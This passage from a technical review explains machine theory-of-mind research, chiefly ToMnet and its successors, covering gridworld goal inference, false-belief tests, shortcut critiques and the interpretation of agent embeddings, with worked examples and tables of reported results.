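The probability of a third "left" is now 0.84. If the second action had been "up", the probability that the agent is near-deterministic would have fallen to 0.05. After five "left" actions in a row, that probability is 0.99.

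Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the mixed ToMnet after five past observations and reported that it had learned to expect both kinds of agent and adjusted its predictions accordingly. It had no separate component for identifying species. Training with the log loss was enough, because identifying an agent's species improves the prediction of its next action.

### What happens with the wrong population

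An observer that has learned one population can go badly wrong in another. When the researchers compared ToMnets on familiar and unfamiliar species of random agent, they gave them a single observed action and measured the KL divergence between each agent's true action probabilities and the prediction. The counting formula gives the average error that an exact Bayesian predictor would make in the same situation, in the same units as the losses above (natural logarithms):

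| Predictor, after one action | Error on agents with α = 0.01 | Error on agents with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior with α = 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| Prior with α = 3 | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| Equal mixture of both priors | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Always 0.2 for each action | 1.55 | 0.12 |

The largest error occurs when a predictor trained on near-deterministic agents is tested on variable ones. After one "left", the predictor with α = 0.01 gives each of the other actions a probability of less than 0.01, but a typical agent from the variable species takes one of those actions three times out of four. The predictor would do far better if it gave every action a probability of 0.2. A predictor trained on variable agents barely improves on uniform guessing when it is tested on a near-deterministic one. Training on both species avoids the worst errors, but the predictions after one action are less accurate than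 those of a predictor trained only on the species being tested.

With random agents, more observation eventually corrects the wrong prior. If an agent has gone left in 30 of 100 steps, the predictor with α = 0.01 gives "left" a probability of 0.30 and the one with α = 3 gives it 0.29. Ortega and colleagues cite a general result that, over a whole sequence, not knowing the agent's kind at the start adds at most log(1/P(θ)) to the loss, where P(θ) is that kind's share of the population. A kind that makes up one in a thousand of the population adds at most 6.9 in total, however long the observation lasts. But if a kind is missing from the population, P(θ) is zero and there is no limit.

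Feder and Urbanke tested such a case with transformers trained on symbols that had two independent parts and a known code. They scrambled the code so that the parts were no longer independent. They calculated in advance that an exact Bayesian predictor with the original prior would keep losing about 2.24 bits per symbol, even on an endless sequence. After 1,024 symbols, a transformer was losing 2.31 bits per symbol, and the exact predictor was losing 2.30 on the same sequences. More data could not help because both predictors could only fit a structure that the new source did not have.

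A population can also leave out agents that change their habits. The random agents' action probabilities never change, so an ideal observer gives old and new evidence equal weight. Suppose a near-deterministic agent goes left five times and then switches permanently to "up". After its first step up, the formula gives "up" a probability of only 0.17, and "up" becomes as likely as "left" only after five such steps. This is the correct inference for a population in which no agent changes. Feder and Urbanke found a similar lasting worsening of predictions when they replaced a source's parameters in the middle of a sequence without resetting the transformer.

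The observer's weights describe the agents in the training population and how common each type was. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this a "general theory of mind", but an observer trained only on gridworld programs would apply the same expectations to a person.

### Finding a planner's goal

Planners are harder to predict than random agents because the same agent moves left in one maze and right in another, depending on where its favourite object is. The observer has to work out what stays constant across mazes. In the simplest goal experiment, the ToMnet received one complete past episode and the starting position in a new maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that its predictions qualitatively matched the planners' behaviour, and that an embedding of two numbers worked about as well as an embedding of eight.

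They then reduced the evidence to between zero and ten snapshots, each showing the agent in a different maze and the single action it took there. One snapshot seldom identifies the goal, but a few can be enough. Suppose an agent steps left in a maze where left is the only best move towards the pink object and one of two equally good moves towards the blue one. The best routes to green and orange start in other directions. These planners choose at random between equally good moves, so the step has probability 1 if the agent prefers pink, 0.5 if it prefers blue and nearly 0 otherwise. If all four preferences were equally likely at first, pink now has a probability of two thirds and blue one third. If the agent then steps up in another maze, towards pink and orange but away from blue, that rules out blue and leaves only pink.

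This is the same reasoning as in Bayesian inverse planning, where a hand-written planner supplies the probabilities. The ToMnet has no planner, so it has to learn from examples which steps lead towards which objects, including when the route goes round a wall.

The average probability the ToMnet assigned to the correct action rose with the number of snapshots. Even with no snapshots, it did better than chance, because planners behave alike in some situations whatever their preferences. For example, they move out of corners, and they go to the only object within reach when walls block the others. Elsewhere in the maze, the ToMnet's predictions without snapshots favored no object overall.

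The researchers also plotted the two-number embeddings of 100 planners, coloured by each agent's true favourite object. The favourite was easy to read from the plot, and agents with no past snapshots lay in the centre. This held even for a ToMnet trained to predict only the next action. The ToMnet never had to output a reward function, but its embedding encoded preferences because they helped to predict behaviour.

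Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as "effectively performing few-shot inverse reinforcement learning". The comparison is fair for these planners, but this was an unusually easy case of reward inference. One object usually carries nearly all of a planner's reward, so identifying that object reveals nearly the whole reward function. The experiment does not show that an embedding would be as easy to read if agents valued two objects at 0.6 and 0.4 and weighed those values against distance.

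Any planner can also use a reward function in any new world, whereas only the prediction net trained with the embedding can use it. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) built an observer for almost the same four-object task, based on a theory of how people remember past decisions. Their observer explicitly infers the agent's reward before predicting its path in a new grid.

The ToMnet also did not remove the degeneracy that Ng and Russell had described. It can disregard the possibility that an agent walked to the pink square without preferring anything, because its training population included no such agent. The choice of population therefore serves the same purpose as Ng and Russell's added assumption about reward.

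### Strong preferences and costly movement

In the last goal experiment, a fifth of the planners had a high penalty of 0.5 per move, so an agent that walks to the nearest object may prefer that object or may just be avoiding a longer walk.

The ambiguity disappears if an agent passes close to a green object and takes a long path to an orange one, because the agent almost certainly doesn't have a high move cost and must value the orange object enough to travel that far. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that after one such episode, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would go to the orange object in a new maze from any starting position.

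A short walk is weaker evidence. Suppose an agent goes straight to a green object that happens to be the nearest. A high-cost agent would nearly always do this, whereas a low-cost agent would do it only if green was its favourite, which is true of about one in four. Weighting each explanation by its share of the population gives

high cost: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

low cost, prefers green: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2

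The two explanations are equally probable, so in a new maze where the green object is far away, an ideal observer should consider the agent about equally likely to go to the green object or to the closest one. In the experiment's corresponding example, the ToMnet became less certain that the agent would choose the same object again and mostly predicted that it would go to a nearby one.

The researchers illustrate each result with one past episode and one new maze, and do not report accuracy figures for this experiment. They also do not compare the ToMnet with an exact Bayesian observer, as they did for the random agents. This would have been feasible, because four possible favourites and two possible penalties per move give only eight main explanations to plan for. Without the comparison, it is unclear whether the ToMnet's leaning towards nearby objects is an error or a correct response to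 details that the rough calculation omits, such as exact path lengths.

The calculation also depends on how common high-cost agents were in training. If half the training agents had been high-cost instead of a fifth, the same short walk to the green object would have made a high move cost four times as probable as a preference for green.

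## Predicting actions that rest on false beliefs

The planners in the goal experiments saw the whole maze, so their preferences and move penalties were enough to explain their routes. An agent that sees only part of its maze may also act on outdated information. Rabinowitz and colleagues used their gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test to find out whether the ToMnet could predict such mistaken actions.

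### How a swap creates a false belief

The test takes place in the mazes with a subgoal, where an agent earns both rewards only if it visits the subgoal before its favourite object. Suppose that an agent with a memory and a 5-by-5 view prefers blue. An episode may then run as follows:

1. The agent passes the blue object and keeps its location in memory.
2. It walks on to look for the subgoal, and the blue object drops out of view.
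3. It steps on the subgoal. With probability 0.1, the other four objects instantly exchange locations at random. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this a swap event.
4. The agent sets off to collect the blue object.

A 5-by-5 view reaches two squares in each direction. If the swap changes anything within that range, the agent can notice it and change course. If every change lies outside that range, the agent receives the same input as it would without a swap, so its memory and the probabilities of its next action are also the same. It heads for the place where it saw the blue object, which may now hold a pink one. The researchers treat this unchanged behaviour as the sign of a false belief.

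The agent's belief is reasonable even though it is false. A random reordering of four objects leaves any given object in place a quarter of the time. After the agent visits the subgoal, an object out of its sight is therefore still in place with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.925, so going back for it is the right choice. The agents had also trained in mazes with swaps and learned to correct their course later in the episode. An unseen swap therefore doesn't change an agent's next step, but it does change the later part of its route.

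The ToMnet's input is the whole grid, so it changes after every swap, including the ones the agent misses. When the agent misses a swap, the ToMnet has to make the same prediction from two different grids. It can infer from past episodes which object the agent prefers and how far the agent sees. The record of the current episode contains the objects' old locations, and the query state contains the new ones.

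### The hand-built Sally-Anne test

For the first tests, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a ToMnet on 40 agents with memories and 5-by-5 views, and tested it on 40 held-out agents of the same kind. Four past episodes showed the ToMnet which object each agent preferred.

The researchers designed a scenario in which the agent sees the blue object, walks away from it to the subgoal and then has to turn left to go back. They forced the agent along this path instead of letting it choose its own moves. By making the path longer, they could place the blue object's original location outside the agent's view when the swap happened. They then measured how much the swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back:

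reduction = [P(left | no swap) − P(left | swap)] / P(left | no swap) × 100%

For example, if an agent turns left with probability 0.8 without a swap and 0.2 with one, the swap reduces the probability of turning left by 75 per cent. The reduction is zero for an agent that cannot see the swap.

As expected, the real agents became much less likely to turn back when the swap happened within two squares, and their behaviour stayed the same when it happened further away. The ToMnet, which was shown the same forced walks and every swap, predicted this pattern. Rabinowitz and colleagues show the sizes of the effects only in charts.

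This version is close to the children's test because the right prediction is the specific place where the agent last saw the object. But the researchers designed the path themselves, and a network might do well on one convenient layout and badly on others.

### Swaps in ordinary mazes

The researchers therefore repeated the test on ordinary mazes drawn at random. They let each agent act freely until it reached the subgoal, and kept only the episodes in which it had already seen its favourite object. They then created two versions of each episode from the subgoal onward, one with a swap and one without, and compared the agent's action probabilities.

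Their measure of the difference was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, with M as their average, it is

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL is the divergence that they had used for the random agents. Suppose that without a swap an agent goes left with probability 0.8 and takes each of the other four actions with probability 0.05. After a visible swap, it goes up with probability 0.75, left with probability 0.1, and takes each of the other three actions with probability 0.05. The divergence is then about 0.34. It would be 0 if the swap had made no difference, and it can never exceed 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

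KL on its own has no such upper limit. If one map of future locations gives a square a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001, that square adds 3.1 to the KL divergence. If the second probability is 0.0001, it adds 4.3, although 0.001 and 0.0001 are both practically zero. Maps of future locations and of beliefs contain many such tiny values, so the researchers preferred the steadier measure. They report that KL generally gave similar results, with more variance.

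The ToMnet predicted that agents would react strongly to nearby swaps and relatively little to distant ones. It still predicted that swaps somewhat beyond the agent's view would have some effect on the agent's next step, so it had not learned a sharp boundary at two squares. It also correctly predicted that an unseen swap would change the agent's route later, once the agent had a chance to discover it.

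In another experiment, agents had different fields of view, so the ToMnet had to infer from past behaviour how far each agent could see. The pattern became more pronounced. The ToMnet predicted that swaps would affect the behaviour of agents with a 9-by-9 view at longer distances than that of agents with a 3-by-3 view.

The agents did not always react as an ideal planner would. After a swap right beside them, agents with a 3-by-3 view changed their next step much more than agents with a 9-by-9 view did. In one example, an agent with a 5-by-5 view hardly reacted when its favourite object appeared above it, but went for the object one step later. Rabinowitz and colleagues speculate, without having analysed this systematically, that an agent with a wide view can wait because the object will still be visible after its next move, whereas a 3-by-3 agent may lose sight of it.

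A control experiment produced the result that surprised the researchers most. They trained a ToMnet on the same agents, but only in episodes without swaps. When they tested it on mazes with swaps, its curves were qualitatively identical to the earlier ones. It still predicted that distant swaps would have little effect on the agent's next step, even though its training data included no examples of an agent missing a swap.

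A possible explanation is that episodes without swaps also contain evidence about what agents know. An agent that has not yet seen the blue object wanders past it when it is three squares away, but an agent that saw it earlier goes straight back to it. To predict both, an observer must learn that an object's location affects an agent only if the agent can see the object or has seen it before. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that this kind of understanding can arise simply from observing competent agents that see only part of their world. They give no special credit to the ToMnet's architecture, which they call very straightforward.

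### Predicting the belief itself

The basic ToMnet predicts only behaviour, so beliefs that do not soon affect an agent's actions are hard to extract from it. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore gave the prediction net another head, which predicts where the agent believes each object is.

To train this head, they needed the agents' beliefs as labels. They had given each agent an extra output that reports a probability for every possible location of each of the five objects, including the subgoal. There are 122 possibilities per object: the 121 squares of the grid and the possibility that the object is absent. The agents learned to make these reports as accurate as they could from what they had seen during the episode. The ToMnet then learned to predict the reports from the agents' behaviour alone, with the loss

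L_belief = −Σ_k Σ_s b_k(s) · log b̂_k(s)

where k indexes the objects, s indexes the 122 possibilities, b_k is the agent's report and b̂_k is the ToMnet's prediction of it.

The ToMnet's loss is lowest when it predicts what the agent believes, even if that belief is false. Suppose the blue object has moved from square A to square B in a swap that the agent missed. A well-calibrated agent that remembers where all four objects were would report a probability of 0.925 for A and 0.025 for each of the other three objects' squares, including B. If the ToMnet predicts this report exactly, its loss for the blue object is 0.35. If it instead uses the object's true location and assigns 0.925 to B and 0.025 to A, its loss is 3.60.

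After training, the ToMnet predicted that a swap would change the agent's reported beliefs only if the agent could see it. It also predicted that agents with a 9-by-9 view could update their beliefs from farther away, again with a gradual cutoff. These predictions are more specific than the earlier ones because they include a location as well as the strength of the agent's reaction.

The labels could still differ from the information an agent acts on. They come from a belief output that reads from the same memory as the agent's policy, but the policy does not use this output. The memory could therefore hold a detail that affects the agent's actions but that the belief output ignores.

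Rabinowitz and colleagues say the method will probably not scale in this form, partly because it needs access to other agents' hidden beliefs during training. A simulated agent can output 610 probabilities at every step, whereas people reveal much less about what they believe. The researchers suggest that people may learn partly from knowledge of their own mental states, which is biased and noisy but might be enough. Doering and colleagues' 2026 model depends on the same kind of access, since the simulator supplies the pedestrians' true beliefs as training labels.

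The other reason is that nobody can list in advance every belief that might matter. People can work out what someone believes about almost anything as needed, but the belief head only predicts where the agent thinks five objects are. It also predicts each object's location separately, so it cannot represent a belief that the blue and pink objects have either both moved or both stayed put. Covering every combination of locations would take 122⁵ probabilities, about 27 billion. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that a future observer might instead form a compact summary of another agent's beliefs and derive specific beliefs from it as needed.

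### Whether a simpler rule would be enough

The soft boundary raises doubts about what the ToMnet learned. In the test with only 5-by-5 agents, every agent could see exactly two squares in each direction, so an observer that had learned this would predict no immediate reaction to a swap further away. The ToMnet's predictions instead declined gradually with distance, which is what one would expect from a rough rule that more distant changes affect the agent's next step less, regardless of what the agent has seen or believes.

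When agents' fields of view vary, an observer's predictions should change somewhat gradually with the distance to the swap. If past episodes make a 7-by-7 and a 9-by-9 view equally likely, the observer should give a swap four squares away an even chance of being visible to the agent. The charts do not distinguish this reasonable uncertainty from a rough rule based on distance.

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mind the gap* that researchers choose a task because people would solve it by thinking about other minds, but training only pushes a network to score well. If an easier rule, or *shortcut*, scores just as well, the network may learn that instead. In their main example, a simulated contest over food, a weaker agent learns to take a banana only when a dominant agent is not watching. The weaker agent seems to understand what the other can see, but it could do equally well by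 using the dominant agent's position and direction and the location of the food. They suggest that a network could exploit combinations of positions and distances in simulated false-belief tests.

They say the tests do not rule out these shortcuts, but they do not claim to have found them inside any network. They also point out that researchers have had the same dispute about studies of chimpanzees and infants for years, and that adults also use shortcuts when distracted. They think a false-belief test is informative about children because no child learns about other minds by taking the test repeatedly, so it checks abilities that developed elsewhere.

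Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin replicated ToMnet with an open-source observer called ToMnet-N, which they describe in a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). ToMnet-N predicts a route one action at a time, trains on more varied maps than the original and has no mental state net. It predicted the agents' routes accurately, including in a test modelled on the Sally-Anne task. But Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin attribute this mainly to recognising patterns from training, since about a tenth of the training data covered false-belief scenarios.

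There is little evidence for that verdict. The paper gives no accuracy figures and does not compare ToMnet-N with a version trained without false-belief scenarios. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin left out the mental state net because they thought it might encourage shortcuts, but in the original design that net can store where the agent saw an object earlier in the episode. Removing it also made the original ToMnet less accurate. In the main experiment with deep reinforcement-learning agents, the action-prediction loss on held-out agents rose from 0.73 to 0.86 without it. ToMnet-N's success may therefore be better evidence of how easy its test was than of what the original ToMnet learned.

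The control experiment by Rabinowitz and colleagues directly counters the claim about training patterns. Their ToMnet produced the same curves when none of its training episodes contained a swap, so it cannot have memorised how agents behave after one. This also comes closer to the standard that Aru and colleagues draw from child development, since the test used a situation that was absent from training. The experiment with mixed fields of view counts against the simplest distance rule, which would predict the same reaction from every agent. The ToMnet adjusted its predictions to each agent, based only on that agent's behaviour.

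Neither result rules out that the network follows a simpler rule, giving less weight to objects beyond a certain distance and estimating that distance for each agent from the agent's past behaviour. A network could learn this rule without ever seeing a swap, because distant objects also have less influence on short-sighted agents in ordinary episodes. The rule would be a form of knowledge about what other agents can see, but it would not represent where an agent thinks an object is.

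In these mazes, an agent sees everything inside its square window and nothing outside it, so whether it can see an object depends only on how far away the object is. This makes the effects of visibility and distance hard to separate. A better test would make some nearby changes invisible. *ToM2Vec* (2026) does this in a layout for Overcooked, a multiplayer cooking game. The layout has eight cupboards, and a player must take an item out of a cupboard to learn what it contains. A player standing right beside a cupboard can therefore be wrong about its contents.

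The tests on ordinary mazes also do not distinguish a false belief from ignorance. An agent that had never seen the blue object would not react to an unseen swap either. Rabinowitz and colleagues selected episodes in which the agent had already seen its favourite object, so they did not compare the two cases. The hand-built test and the belief head give better evidence on this distinction because both require a prediction about a particular location.

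### A test that depends on memory

In the original tests, the agent's current episode took place in one small maze that the observer could see in full. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), who also designed the ToMnet variant with averaged episode vectors, used a harder environment in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*. The agent walks through a row of adjoining rooms, and only the room it is in is lit. The observer cannot see the others, so it has to remember what they contained.

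The false-belief test uses three rooms and proceeds as follows:

1. The agent starts in a room with keys of different colours and sees where they are.
2. It passes through a second room, which contains only balls that have nothing to do with the task.
3. In the third room it finds a box, whose colour determines which key it must fetch.
4. It returns to the key room. While it was away, the keys may have changed places without its knowledge.
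5. As the agent enters the key room, the observer must predict its successor representation, or map of future locations.

By step 5, the observer can see where the keys are now, but to predict a mistaken route it has to recall where the keys were at the start and which colour the box was. The agent has walked through the ball room twice since the start. Past episodes don't help the observer identify the goal, because the agent learns it only during the current episode. They can still show how the agent behaves, such as how close it has to be to notice a key.

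ToMnet compresses its observations into a summary that may lose older details. The new observer, ToMMY, keeps a separate record of each step. It selects the ten steps of the current episode most similar to the present situation and uses them to look up related steps in the agent's past episodes. It then weights the ten steps again by their estimated relevance to the prediction.

ToMMY's maps were closer to the agent's actual route than the ToMnet's, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence at the same three discounts that Rabinowitz and colleagues used. Nguyen and colleagues report this only as a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. They also plotted which steps ToMMY selected in two examples, where it gave high weight to the agent's first visit to the key room and to the moment the agent found the box. In one example, the first weighting favoured the irrelevant ball room, and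 the second corrected this.

ToMMY also did better than the ToMnet in an easier test without false beliefs, in which the agent picked up a ball of its favourite colour in the first room and then walked past balls of other colours. Over four training runs, ToMMY predicted the preferred colour more accurately, including in episodes with five rooms after training on three. However, all the observers, including ToMMY with its better memory, failed to predict the rare step at which the agent picks something up unless the researchers rebalanced the training data so that rare actions appeared more often.

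The key-room test is harder to pass with a distance rule, because distance doesn't reveal where the right key used to be. But an observer could do well by always predicting from the first layout it saw. In the scenario that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the keys move only while the agent is away, so the observer would not need to work out whether the agent had noticed the change. Adding episodes in which the agent watches the keys move would show whether ToMMY can distinguish the two cases. Without them, the test mainly shows that an observer needs access to the relevant earlier events, and that a single compressed summary can lose them.

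### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

All the tests so far concern first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world. A second-order belief is about another person's belief, such as where Anna thinks that Ben thinks the ball is. Children usually pass tests of second-order beliefs a few years after they pass first-order ones. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, claim that a neural network can progress from first-order to second-order beliefs without any training on the second-order ones.

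Wang and Wang's network is a small language model with about 370 million parameters, trained from scratch on short written stories rather than on agents in a gridworld. In each story, four to six people enter a room and leave it one at a time. Before leaving, each person puts an object into one of three or four containers, and nobody comes back. Every training question was about where one person thinks the object is. Wang and Wang trained separate networks in 12 conditions that differed in the number of people, containers and meetings between people, with 1.0 to 1.3 million stories in each.

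The networks learned the first-order questions almost perfectly. In the conditions with three containers, they then correctly answered 56 to 79 per cent of second-order questions and 46 to 69 per cent of third-order questions. Random guessing among the containers would give 33 per cent, and Wang and Wang conclude from this comparison that the ability generalises spontaneously.

Random guessing is too weak a comparison. Suppose Ben puts the ball in the box and leaves while Anna is still in the room. Anna then moves it to the drawer and leaves too. She thinks the ball is in the drawer, but she thinks Ben thinks it is in the box. If Anna had left before Ben, she would not know what he did with the ball. The study's answer key is based on the assumption that she would then think he shares her belief. In that case, a model can correctly answer "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the ball is?" by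 reporting where Anna thinks it is.

A network that ignored Ben and reported Anna's own belief would therefore often be right. With n people and m cases in which one person stayed behind to see another leave, the probability that Anna saw Ben leave is m / [n(n − 1)]. Even then, the two beliefs agree by chance once in q times, where q is the number of containers. The expected accuracy of this rule is

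1 − m / [n(n − 1)] × (1 − 1/q)

For four people, four such meetings and three containers, this gives 1 − 4/12 × 2/3, or 78 per cent. The calculation assumes that the stories sample people and containers uniformly, as the study describes. The results for three containers compare as follows:

| People | Meetings | Network, second-order questions | Reporting the first person's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
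| 4 | 4 | 79% | 78% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 77% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 84% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 82% |
| 6 | 9 | 56% | 80% |

The network beats the rule by about one percentage point in the smallest condition and does worse in all the others. With four containers, it is about two points ahead in the smallest condition and behind in the other five. A network trained only on first-order questions might well answer the new question as if it were a familiar one about Anna, or sometimes about Ben. That mix of first-order answers could produce scores in this range without any reasoning about nested beliefs.

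Larger networks did better. Wang and Wang report that with around a billion parameters, accuracy settled above 80 per cent on both second- and third-order questions. The third-order result is more interesting, because the simple rule of reporting the first person's own belief is correct less often when the question involves three people. To show that the network had learned something about nested beliefs, Wang and Wang would need to score separately the questions that this rule gets wrong.

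In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), a small network reads similar stories, each from one person's point of view, and learns only which events that person observed. A fixed logical operator turns this into what the person believes, and applying the operator twice gives a second-order belief. The ability to nest beliefs is therefore built in rather than learned. The paper's comparisons also include a simple rule based on the object's first location.

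## What the agent embeddings contain and whether they can be edited

Researchers cannot tell from accurate predictions whether the ToMnet's character embedding holds an agent's favourite colour, its field of view or a mixture of habits with no everyday name, or whether its mental state embedding holds beliefs at all. They have therefore removed the embeddings, plotted them and, in later models, edited parts of them to see how the predictions change.

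### Removing and shuffling the embeddings

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained four versions of the ToMnet on the three species of deep reinforcement-learning agents. One had both embeddings, two had only one of them, and the last had neither and saw nothing but the query state. The researchers then took the full version and, without retraining it, shuffled its embeddings among the 16 agents in a batch. The losses on held-out agents were as follows:

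| Version | Action loss | Consumption loss | Successor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, mental state shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both, character shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both, both shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

An action loss of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.33 for the correct action, compared with 0.48 for the full version. The object an agent will consume depends mostly on its preference, and the character embedding alone predicts it almost as well as both embeddings together, with a consumption loss of 0.16 compared with 0.14. The mental state embedding helps more with predicting the next action, which also depends on what the agent has already done in the current maze.

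Shuffling the embeddings, so that the prediction net receives another agent's embedding, raises the action loss to 2.02, which shows that the net uses them. This loss is worse than the 1.61 the net would get by giving all five actions equal probability, because it makes confident predictions about the wrong agent.

But shuffling does not identify what the embeddings contain, since the loss would rise in the same way whether the eight numbers encoded "prefers pink" or "turns left at walls". The size of the rise is also a poor measure of how much useful information an embedding holds, because shuffled inputs contradict each other. For example, a shuffled mental state embedding comes from a maze with walls and objects in different places, and the network never trained on such combinations. Training a ToMnet without the character embedding raises the action loss from 0.73 to 0.98, while shuffling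 that embedding raises it to 1.69. The smaller increase measures the information that the other inputs cannot replace, and shuffling adds the error caused by false information.

A network's dependence on an embedding also varies with its other inputs. Shuffling the mental state embedding raises the action loss to 1.65 in the version with only that embedding, but only to 1.20 in the full version, because the character embedding is still correct.

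The version without a character embedding was also the only one that was clearly worse at predicting the actions of unfamiliar agents (a loss of 0.98) than those of familiar ones (0.83). Rabinowitz and colleagues do not explain the gap. The network may have learned to recognise individual training agents from their opening moves, which would not help with new agents.

### Making eight numbers readable

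The deep reinforcement-learning agents were harder to summarise than the planners, whose favourite objects were easy to read from two-number embeddings. The ToMnet trained poorly when the embeddings had two numbers, and when they had eight, Rabinowitz and colleagues could discern hardly any structure in them. They suggest that the prediction net was deep enough to decode almost any arrangement, so the character net didn't need to learn an orderly one. For example, a preference for pink could be spread over all eight numbers, or take one form for sighted agents with memory and another for those without.

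They added that pressure with a *variational information bottleneck*, a penalty on how much information an embedding carries. The character net no longer outputs eight fixed numbers. For each of the eight dimensions it outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the prediction net receives a random draw from it. A wide distribution blurs the difference between one agent and another. The mental state net changes in the same way, and the loss gains a new term:

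L_bottleneck = β · KL(q_char ‖ p_char) + β · KL(q_mental ‖ p_mental)

Here q is the distribution computed for the current agent, p is a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single dimension, the KL divergence is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the network leaves a dimension at μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every agent, the dimension carries no information and adds nothing to the loss. If it uses the dimension to place an agent precisely at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, the divergence is 3.81. At the final β of 0.01 this adds 0.038 to the loss, so the precision helps overall only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that. Rabinowitz and colleagues raised β gradually from zero over 500,000 training steps, which let the network learn to predict before the penalty became strong.

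The penalised network used only four of its eight dimensions. Two separated the three species, and the other two separated the preferred objects. The remaining four stayed at the fixed Gaussian for every agent. The penalty does not refer to species or colours, and the ToMnet received no labels for either.

The embedding did not encode a blind agent's preferred object, and the ToMnet left the two preference dimensions at their default. These agents had trained with a reward for one colour, but they could not see colours, so the preference had no effect on their behaviour. The ToMnet therefore could not infer the preference, and storing it would not have improved its predictions.

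A second population, with varied fields of view, gave a similar result. Two dimensions represented the field of view and three represented the preferred object. The four preferences were roughly equally far apart, forming a tetrahedron, and their arrangement was the same for every field of view. Blind agents and those with a 3-by-3 view were easy to tell apart from the rest, but agents with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 views overlapped. Past behaviour may not distinguish them, or distinguishing them may not improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty.

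To interpret these plots, Rabinowitz and colleagues coloured each agent by its true species or preference, which they knew because they had built the agents. With agents of unknown design, an observer might produce equally neat clusters that nobody could identify. The researchers also give no separate prediction losses for the penalised ToMnet, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost in making the embedding readable.

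### Two kinds of wall-follower

One set of clusters did not match any label. The penalised embeddings of the sighted agents without memory fell into two groups that the researchers had not known about, even though all these agents had the same architecture and had learned the same task.

To find the difference, Rabinowitz and colleagues set the character embedding to the average of one group, then to the average of the other, and compared the ToMnet's predictions for every square of the same maze. One group explored anti-clockwise and the other clockwise. The agents were following the right-hand or the left-hand rule, two classic ways to explore a maze by keeping one side to the wall. An agent without memory needs some such rule, and the two directions work equally well. Which one a network learned presumably depended on chance during training.

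This is the best example in the original experiments of researchers using an observer to learn something new about artificial agents, which was the purpose they emphasised most. The evidence comes from the ToMnet's predictions in a few mazes. Counting left and right turns in the agents' own walks would be a simple independent check, but the researchers do not report doing this.

### Decoding a mental state and editing it

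The wall-follower comparison changed the whole embedding at once, so it could show how one type of agent differs from another, but not how a particular agent would behave if one of its beliefs were different.

*Editing* a property such as a preference or belief means changing it inside the network and letting the network recompute its predictions. This goes further than *decoding*, which only extracts the property from the network's internal numbers. A useful edit has to change only the intended property, and the new prediction should match what the agent would do if its mind had changed in that way.

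The ToMnet's belief head can be used to decode an agent's beliefs but not to edit them, because the belief and action heads branch off from the same shared network and neither feeds into the other. If the belief head predicts that the agent thinks the blue object is on square A, changing A to B in that output would not change the action prediction, even though an agent with the new belief would walk somewhere else. To edit the belief, a researcher would have to alter the mental state embedding without knowing which of its 3,872 numbers represent the blue object.

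### Traits that change the predictor

Trait-ToM, the ToMnet variant that Nguyen and colleagues designed in 2022, gives an agent's character a more direct influence on the predictions. It uses the character embedding to generate some of the prediction net's weights, whereas the ToMnet passes the embedding to that net as extra input. Nguyen and colleagues call these generated weights *fast weights* because the network computes them anew for each observed agent.

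The generated weights belong to two layers:

h = σ(W₁ f(s, e_mental) + b₁)

e_pred = W₂ h + b₂

Here, s is the query state, f is a network that extracts features from s and the mental state embedding, and σ is a nonlinear function. A second network, called a hypernetwork, produces the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ from the agent's character embedding. Separate heads then use the vector e_pred to predict the agent's preferred colour, current intention, next action and future locations.

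Suppose an input x is 1 when a blue door is to the left and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 for agents that prefer blue. A layer that receives both as inputs computes a sum such as ax + bc, so the door has the same effect, a, for every agent. If c determines the weight on x, the door can attract the agents that prefer blue and have no effect on the others. The ToMnet can also represent this interaction, but it needs several layers to do so, and Trait-ToM's design makes it easier to learn.

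Nguyen and colleagues compared the two networks on the random searchers and guess-testers of their key-and-door gridworld, with slightly fewer parameters in Trait-ToM. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted intentions, averaged over six runs, when the observer saw the whole grid:

| Order of agents in training | Agents tested | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | Random searchers | 88.1% | 91.0% |
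| All types mixed | Guess-testers | 75.9% | 82.1% |
| Guess-testers first | Random searchers | 53.2% | 55.6% |
| Guess-testers first | Guess-testers | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| Random searchers first | Random searchers | 36.6% | 47.3% |
| Random searchers first | Guess-testers | 46.6% | 54.6% |

Trait-ToM was more accurate in every condition, and its largest gains came where the ToMnet did worst. The gains on single actions were smaller. With mixed training they were 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, which for the guess-testers is less than the variation between runs. Both networks predicted steps forward equally well, but Trait-ToM was better at predicting turns, which depend more on the individual agent.

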